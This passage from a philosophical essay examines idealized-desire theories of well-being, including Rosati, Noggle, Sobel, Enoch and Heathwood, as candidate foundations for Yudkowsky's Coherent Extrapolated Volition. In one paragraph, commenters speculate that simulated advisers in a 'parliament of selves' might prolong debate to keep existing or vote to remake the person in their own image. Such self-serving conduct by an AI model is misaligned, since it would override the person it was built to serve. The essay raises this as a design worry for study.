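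These relative ratings already make people's choices inconsistent, so Yudkowsky would have the AI convert them into ratings of the outcomes themselves anyway. The informed self would also have an accurate model of Fred and would know that moving from 20 to 30 would bring him great joy. Another commenter thought the obvious advice was to raise Fred to the adviser's level, since anyone able to produce such an adviser must know how to do that. But an AI might be able to model a wiser Fred in software without being able to change the living one, and Fred might not want to be changed.

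The conversion removes a bias, but it can't help if an informed, unbiased Fred still sincerely thinks that a life of fishing and gossip isn't worth living. The two Freds then disagree about what matters, which is Rosati's problem again. Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves may veto but not command would stop the informed Fred from ordering a death, but it might not stop him from vetoing the medicine.

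### An adviser who only has to come from you

If the adviser doesn't have to be Fred, perhaps he only has to develop from Fred. An extrapolated agent, as crazy88 and the co-author use the term, does so by definition. This requirement handles the case of the copy in the computer and rules out the generic human, who doesn't develop from anyone in particular.

Developing from a person is only a weak connection to them, though, since the neo-Nazi also developed from Noggle. In the same comment, Yudkowsky considers a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks it a great idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would like his current values to judge the experiences his future selves might have, including how much it matters that those selves get what they want. He admits that this moves the difficulty to another part of the problem, because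 someone has to specify a concern for future selves that doesn't just adopt their desires.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis replying to Rosati, looks for the link between a person and their informed self in the person's ideals. Rosati objected that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't deal with someone whose ideals conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers that the ideals are themselves among the motives. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a post on a philosophy blog, Rosati writes that each of us has a "self-ideal", a conception of the sort of person we are that we usually live up to imperfectly, so the two largely agree here. Beaulieu's reply works well for Yudkowsky's Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to be free of hatred. When his informed self has no hatred and wants Steve left alone, this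 reflects something Fred already wanted.

It does less for Martha if she has no wish to be kinder. Beaulieu also claims that the changes a person goes through in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so the informed judgement keeps its authority. That claim needs a standard of benefit. If the informed self supplies the standard, its authority rests on its own judgement. If the actual person supplies it, Rosati can ask why Martha should count new empathy as a benefit. Any other standard would imply that something can be good for a person regardless of what they would want.

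### Giving priority to the core self

Noggle proposes to idealize only part of a person. He pictures the mind as a web, with a few very general desires and convictions near the centre. Some are probably common to everybody, such as the desires for food, love and self-esteem. Others are a person's own projects and values, such as raising a family or fighting oppression. Beliefs about how to satisfy these central desires connect them to more particular wants, and whims and passing perceptions lie at the edge. You can't imagine changing a central desire without imagining becoming someone else, but your whims and perceptions change every day without making you a different person.

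The AI should therefore correct the edge and hold the core fixed. Cathy gets her cat, but the small-time politician isn't converted to the Klan, because that would alter his core. This answers Rosati, because the corrected wishes serve what a person cares about most. The question of what the person would want is also more likely to have an answer. Noggle compares asking what he would want as a neo-Nazi to asking what he would want after a lobotomy, when it isn't clear which parts of him would remain to want anything.

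Restricting correction in this way protects false beliefs along with values. Noggle counts religious convictions among the beliefs that usually lie near the centre. If the farmer who fasts for the god of the harvest has built his life around that god, an AI that followed Noggle would leave the belief alone, and he would go hungry every spring to no benefit. The centre can also include cruel desires, and Noggle accepts that evil people might flourish by satisfying theirs. He separates well-being from the question of what sort of person to be, which he thinks moral ideals help to answer, much as one might separate asking for a good chess move from asking whether to play chess. That is a defensible use of the word "well-being", but it doesn't suit CEV, which Yudkowsky wanted to carry people's moral growth forward and not just serve the values they start with.

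Core values can also conflict with each other. In an example that Noggle takes from Rosati, a man he calls Randy has organized his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy is lonely because other people find him rude and dogmatic, and he badly wants friends. If both commitments are central, correcting what lies outside the core won't settle which one he should give up. Noggle suggests that he ask which choice would preserve most of his other core values, like sailors rebuilding a ship while at sea. Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between the core and the rest, so beyond some point it becomes unclear whether the AI is finding out what Randy wants or deciding who he will be.

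### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and the co-author, building on an idea of Bostrom's, accept that a person has many advisers and propose to let them vote. The AI would model versions of the person who developed from different starting times and along different paths, appoint some of them to a parliament, and let them trade votes with one another.

Trading could help Nora, whose plans for her inheritance depended on which book she read first. Suppose 50 of the 100 members want her to give nearly everything to famine relief and 50 want her to keep it. If the generous members care mostly about the worst-hit region and the others mostly about a secure home, they could agree that she should buy a small flat and give away the rest. A search for wishes that all the Noras share would have missed this compromise. But the number of members on each side depends on how the AI produced them. If it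 let 80 of them read the famine memoir first, the generous side could win every vote without offering anything. crazy88 and the co-author see a similar danger. If most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, choosing members at random could give the insane ones control of the vote.

Commenters under the post doubted that the members would serve the original person. One suggested that they might prolong the debate to keep existing, or vote for whatever life would make her most like themselves. Or they might decide that she isn't really one of them and choose whatever life would be most amusing to watch. Another commenter proposed fixing criteria beforehand that the original person would accept, such as a weighted score for long life, happiness, children and influence on the world. Someone replied that a person who could already write such a formula would not need advisers.

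The parliament's inventors would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew its verdict. This modest claim is plausible, because you might learn a lot from hearing a hundred versions of yourself argue, even if you dismissed the vote. The parliament gives Sobel's conflicting advisers a procedure for reaching a decision, though the contemptuous adviser still has a seat. Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model anyone had yet offered.

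### What distance measures

Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps with some of this. He measures it from the person as they are now, so it behaves like Parfit's connectedness rather than continuity. Even if the million-year Fred changed by steps so small that he accepted each one, he is at long distance from the Fred who set out. The man who learns about the box is at short distance, and the educated islander is at medium distance. Human helpers should stop at short distance, which also preserves the actual person's authority. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested.

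But Fred might find a wish repellent even after a clear explanation. Yudkowsky describes a long-distance volition as "blankly incomprehensible" to your present self, rather than outrageous or annoying. Noggle understands what the neo-Nazi wants, so that wish isn't at long distance. It isn't at short distance either, because he would never readily agree to it. It fits medium distance, because an education thorough enough to make Noggle a neo-Nazi would presumably make the wish look obvious to him in retrospect. The scale could therefore place the neo-Nazi at the same distance as an islander who has studied physics. It is wrong in the opposite direction for Jones's ten-thousand-page proof.

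Distance also depends partly on custom. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see regret after such a change as a short-distance matter, like regret over box A. A later self can also fail to understand an earlier one. Yudkowsky says one of his younger selves is so distant that he sometimes can't guess what that self was thinking. An adviser a million years older than Fred might have the same trouble, unless the AI gave him a detailed record of Fred and he still saw why any of it had mattered.

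One could measure how strongly the present person would object to becoming the adviser. This would distinguish the neo-Nazi from the educated islander, but it would also count against Shemmer's man on the island, who lost his hatred.

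## Why an idealized self's wishes should count, and how the idealization is chosen

Even if the informed Fred is close enough to the actual Fred to speak for him, it isn't obvious why his wishes should count for more than the ones Fred has now. David Enoch raised this problem for full-information theories in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using the example of a watch. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads, and a well-kept watch is more likely to match it. Now suppose the time were whatever the watch read, so that if it read ten past three, it would be ten past three however weak the battery was. Cleaning the mechanism might then change the time, but it couldn't make the watch more accurate.

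Enoch argues that if wants make things good, as these theories hold, then idealizing them cannot make them more accurate, because there are no independent facts about goodness for them to match.

### Four reasons to idealize

Enoch looked for reasons that desire theorists could give for idealizing and, as Sobel reports, considered four. The most natural is that informed wants are better at detecting what is good, just as a serviced watch is better at telling the time. This reason works for someone who thinks that some things are good for Fred whether or not any version of him wants them. But that person has given up the idea that wants make things good.

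A desire theorist could instead point out that idealized wants give the right verdicts. Fred's present wants might make a glass of bleach good for him, but his informed wants wouldn't. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that the verdicts are right in every case. He thinks a theory needs more, because many theories could give the same verdicts. For example, a complete list of everything good for Fred would get every case right without explaining any of them.

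David Lewis defended giving weight to idealized wishes by appealing to what people ordinarily do. Before taking a job abroad, you might try to imagine living there, and trust your wishes more once you had. People also trust their wants most in matters of taste, where they have usually tried the options. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, that one option really would be better for them and that imagining the options fully helps them see which. If so, the practice treats informed wants as evidence of what is good.

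The last option is to keep the practice and drop that belief. On this revisionary view, ordinary thinking about value is confused, and the theorist offers a replacement that preserves as much of it as possible. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't undermine this view, and concludes that only revisionary theories are likely to be able to justify their idealization. The concession is large, since Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton among those who offered revisionary theories. Someone could defend CEV the same way, but would then have to admit that the AI pursues a substitute for what people ordinarily mean by "good".

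Sobel also doubts that the first two reasons explain why so many philosophers idealize. If they were designing a theory to match answers they already had, they would be unlikely to choose an informed self whose wishes nobody can work out.

### What information gets right

Sobel accepts that idealizing must make something more accurate, and he says it is the person's picture of the option, as in his ice-cream test. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart has a picture of that marriage. What the marriage would really be like doesn't depend on what she wants and isn't a fact about value, so an AI could correct her picture without assuming that she should or shouldn't want the real marriage.

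Enoch also argued that desire theorists should favour actual wants from the start, and that idealizing is just a patch for the bad verdicts this gives. Railton wanted a person's good to engage or suit that person, and Williams wanted people's reasons to be able to explain what they do. Enoch thinks both ideas concern people as they are. Sobel answers that a food can suit you before you have tried it. He adds that Williams required reasons only to be capable of moving people, to allow for someone who isn't moved by a reason they have. Counting every actual want could still leave a person's good feeling alien, since some people are alienated from their own wants, such as a craving they are trying to overcome. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

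Sobel's reply works well for "knew more" when the added facts describe the options, but it doesn't cover every fact an AI might supply. The printout of the campaigner's bitterness doesn't describe what a world without green shoes would be like, so the campaigner's picture of the ban could be completely accurate without it.

The reply gives less support to "thought faster". More thought sometimes gives a person a more accurate idea of what he wants, as when the banana-seeker realizes that the ropes and sticks will take all afternoon. But suppose the man who wants revenge on the Capulets already imagines the revenge and its aftermath accurately, and his anger cools during another year of reflection. He has learned nothing more about what the revenge would be like, so on Sobel's reasoning his later wish has no better claim than his original one to be a wish for the real thing.

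Sobel mentions a second rationale, in the spirit of David Hume, that might cover both clauses. Reason discovers what is true, and desires can't be true or false. But when a person forms a desire with all the facts in view, reason has influenced it as far as it can, and that person is more rational. Reason also draws conclusions, so more time to think could count as an improvement on the same grounds. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it doesn't seem to be what most desire theorists had in mind. Lillehammer objects that it relies on a normative idea, that of being more rational, so it can't fully support a theory meant to do without such ideas. The rationale also wouldn't cover the man whose anger simply cools, unless calm is more rational than anger.

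Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both missed that it can play very different roles in a desire theory. CEV's first two clauses, "knew more" and "thought faster", seem to be an example, because a justification for giving Fred more facts doesn't by itself justify giving him another thousand years to think.

### Doing without an idealized self

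The alternative is to count what people actually want, which Enoch thought would give hopeless verdicts. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) defends this alternative. According to *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), part of Murphy's case is that there are no instrumental desires. If so, the person reaching for the bleach wants to quench their thirst but doesn't want what is in the glass. They falsely believe that drinking it will quench their thirst. Drinking the bleach gives them nothing they want, and we can see that without imagining an informed version of them.

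Murphy also sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Suppose a girl takes up the violin because she wrongly thinks her grandmother played it, and comes to love playing for its own sake. Learning the truth about her grandmother might spoil her pleasure, but it's hard to believe that playing was never good for her.

The harder case is a drink that does quench thirst but causes illness. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, imagines being thirsty beside a polluted river. On the theory he defends, each satisfied desire for something wanted for its own sake is good in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one is bad in the same proportion. Suppose the desire to quench the thirst has a strength of 5, and the illness would frustrate other desires, such as being able to eat and go out, with a combined strength of 30. Leaving out everything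 the two futures have in common, the comparison looks like this:

| | Drink from the river | Stay thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| First few minutes | +5 | −5 |
| The following week | −30 | 0 |
| Total | −25 | −5 |

Quenching the thirst is bad for the person once all its effects count, but it is good in itself. Someone who was going to die a few minutes later whatever they did would be better off having had the drink.

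This account has some advantages over idealizing. Suppose a man with a new and severe allergy to cherries badly wants a slice of cherry pie. To explain why the pie is bad for him, an idealizer has to assume that he would stop wanting it if he knew about the allergy, and he might not. Heathwood only needs the allergic reaction to frustrate more of the man's desires than the pie satisfies. Heathwood also avoids a problem that Griffin raised about caviar. Griffin might love it after training his palate, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. Railton's advice model can avoid this problem too, if the informed Griffin wants his untrained self to have something else.

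Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. So if a woman marries her sweetheart and soon wishes she hadn't, she gains nothing from having got what she used to want. The account can also explain why someone with no interest in pineapple should try it, since the first bite would create a desire for the taste and satisfy it at once.

But if creating and then satisfying a desire makes someone's life better, an addiction could too. Parfit imagined injecting you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. You satisfy an extra strong desire every day, yet few people would call this a benefit.

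Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, tries to solve this by counting only what a person finds genuinely appealing, not what they are merely disposed to pursue. The addict takes the injection without being attracted to it. This is plausible, but it means a theory without an idealized self still has to choose which wants count. Enoch had already raised this point against Donald Hubin, who counts only intrinsic desires, and against Noggle, who favours the desires people identify with. He thought both had to justify their choice, just as idealizers do.

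An AI that followed Heathwood would use its own knowledge to predict outcomes, so it would keep people away from the bleach and the river about as reliably as one that followed CEV. But it would count a ban on green shoes as good for the campaigner for as long as the campaigner was attracted to the ban, whatever was on the printout. It might also have a reason to give people new desires that were appealing and easy to satisfy. An AI that followed CEV would first have to work out whether people would want it to do that.

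### Who chooses the procedure

Even if there is good reason to idealize, somebody still has to decide how. Fred could get all the facts at once or gradually, think for a year or a million years, and do so alone or with friends. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith argues that many such procedures are available and may give different answers about what a person values. If nothing is valuable for you independently of your attitudes, no further fact makes one of these procedures the correct one. He concludes that choosing among them is itself an act of valuing.

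We can't leave the choice of idealization procedure to the idealized self, because we need a procedure to find that self. Suppose Nora has to choose between two procedures. One makes her imagine famine as vividly as possible, and the other gives her the same information calmly, in tables and reports. The vivid procedure would lead her to think that nobody understands famine without feeling something of what it is like, while the calm one would lead her to think that strong feelings distort judgement. Each version of Nora would recommend trusting the procedure that produced her.

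The actual Nora could choose the procedure using her current values. If she prefers the vivid procedure because she thinks compassion is a kind of understanding, she has already taken a position on how much compassion matters, which is one of the things she wanted to learn from the procedure. She may have good reasons for her choice, but they are reasons she holds now, before any idealization.

This result has some appeal because it gives the actual person a reason to listen. Rosati proposed a similar theory in 1996. Sobel calls it "two-tier internalism" and describes it as based on the idealized desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. Martha could say "So what?" to an informed self with much more empathy than she has, but it is harder for her to dismiss an adviser formed under conditions she accepts. Requiring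 people to be sober and aware is itself a small idealization, though few people would dispute it.

CEV faces a difficulty because people would accept different conditions for idealization. One person might trust only what she would want after learning all of modern science, and another only what he would want after a year of prayer and fasting. Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say in the conditions, but the AI has to work out what they wish, and it begins by supposing that they knew more and thought faster. The man who trusts prayer might object that this first step already favours the woman who trusts science.

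### Finding out what people value

crazy88 and the co-author distinguish defining a person's good from finding it out, and this distinction might also answer Enoch's objection. If CEV only finds out what a person's good is, Enoch's watch example supports it, because improving an instrument makes sense when there is something for it to measure. This defence depends on what the AI is trying to measure.

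Extrapolated volition might be meant to measure goods that don't depend on anyone's wants. Idealizing people's wants would then be as reasonable as cleaning a watch, but we would need some reason to think that informed human wants detect those goods. We can't check this the way we check a watch against other clocks, because we have no second way to measure what is good.

Alternatively, the AI might be measuring what a person already values, which is a fact about the person's mind. That fits the diamond and bleach cases, where the person's aim stays the same and the AI corrects a mistake about how to achieve it. It doesn't fit Nora, whose final concern for strangers depended on which book she read first. Neither result was already there for the AI to discover. Her disposition to respond differently to the two orders was already there, but it doesn't tell the AI which result to act on.

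The defence is hard to apply to Arbital's account of "right", which comes close to defining the word as the output of the extrapolation. We then face Enoch's question again and have to explain why "right" should mean the output of this process rather than that of a simpler or longer one. A supporter could take the revisionary option that Enoch left open.

crazy88 and the co-author have something more practical in mind. They want an early AI to use the method to decide what kind of superintelligence to create, so that people end up in what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". In his comment under their post, Yudkowsky also gives an engineer's reason for the clauses. Adding true information to a model of someone's decisions, running it for longer and giving it more knowledge of itself all sound like things a computer could do, at least approximately. He hopes such a procedure would cover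 the things people would later regret asking for, without relying on programmers to foresee them. This explains why a programmer would begin with these clauses. A procedure can be easy to compute, though, and still produce wishes that nobody has a reason to follow.

### Why knowledge and speed come first

Yudkowsky's other defence is that the AI has to answer its questions in a certain order. It can't start from a wiser Fred, because it needs a definition of wisdom to find him. Yudkowsky illustrates this circularity by replacing "wise" with a made-up word, "flongy", since nobody could learn what that means by asking how they would define it if they were flongy. So the AI begins with a Fred who knows more and has thought for longer, and puts the question to each improved Fred in turn until the answer stops changing. The first round has to use conditions that don't depend on Fred's idea of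 wisdom, and Yudkowsky thinks "knew more" and "thought faster" meet this requirement.

Extra time comes closest to being neutral. A programmer can specify another year of thinking without any view about what makes a person wise, but must still choose where and with whom Fred spends it. Thinking smarter, which Yudkowsky added to the clause, is much less neutral. Extra neurons might make Fred better at mathematics, reading faces or imagining dangers, and deciding which of these is an improvement requires some idea of how a person ought to think.

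"Knew more" also falls short of the requirement, since it is value-laden even by Arbital's own account. The circularity returns directly if the added knowledge includes moral facts. For example, if the AI told Fred as a fact that wise people forgive their enemies, it would be supplying part of the definition it was about to ask him for.

These choices would matter less if every starting point led to the same answer, but repeating the question doesn't guarantee that. Suppose Fred's idea of wisdom lies somewhere between pure caution, at 0, and pure generosity, at 1. In each round, an improved Fred who starts above 0.5 moves halfway to 1, and one who starts below 0.5 moves halfway to 0:

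| Starting point | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Both sequences converge, as Yudkowsky's method requires, but to opposite ends of the scale. The first round may have put Fred at 0.52 rather than 0.48 only because the AI showed him one more photograph.

The order-of-evaluation argument does support a weaker claim. "Knew more" can come before "wiser" if it depends less on values, even if it isn't free of them. Almost everyone would agree that Fred should know which box holds the diamond, whatever they think wisdom is, but far fewer would agree on how many photographs of a famine he should see. An AI could therefore limit the first round to facts that nearly every procedure would include. That would avoid most of the dispute, but it might leave many people wanting almost exactly what they want now.
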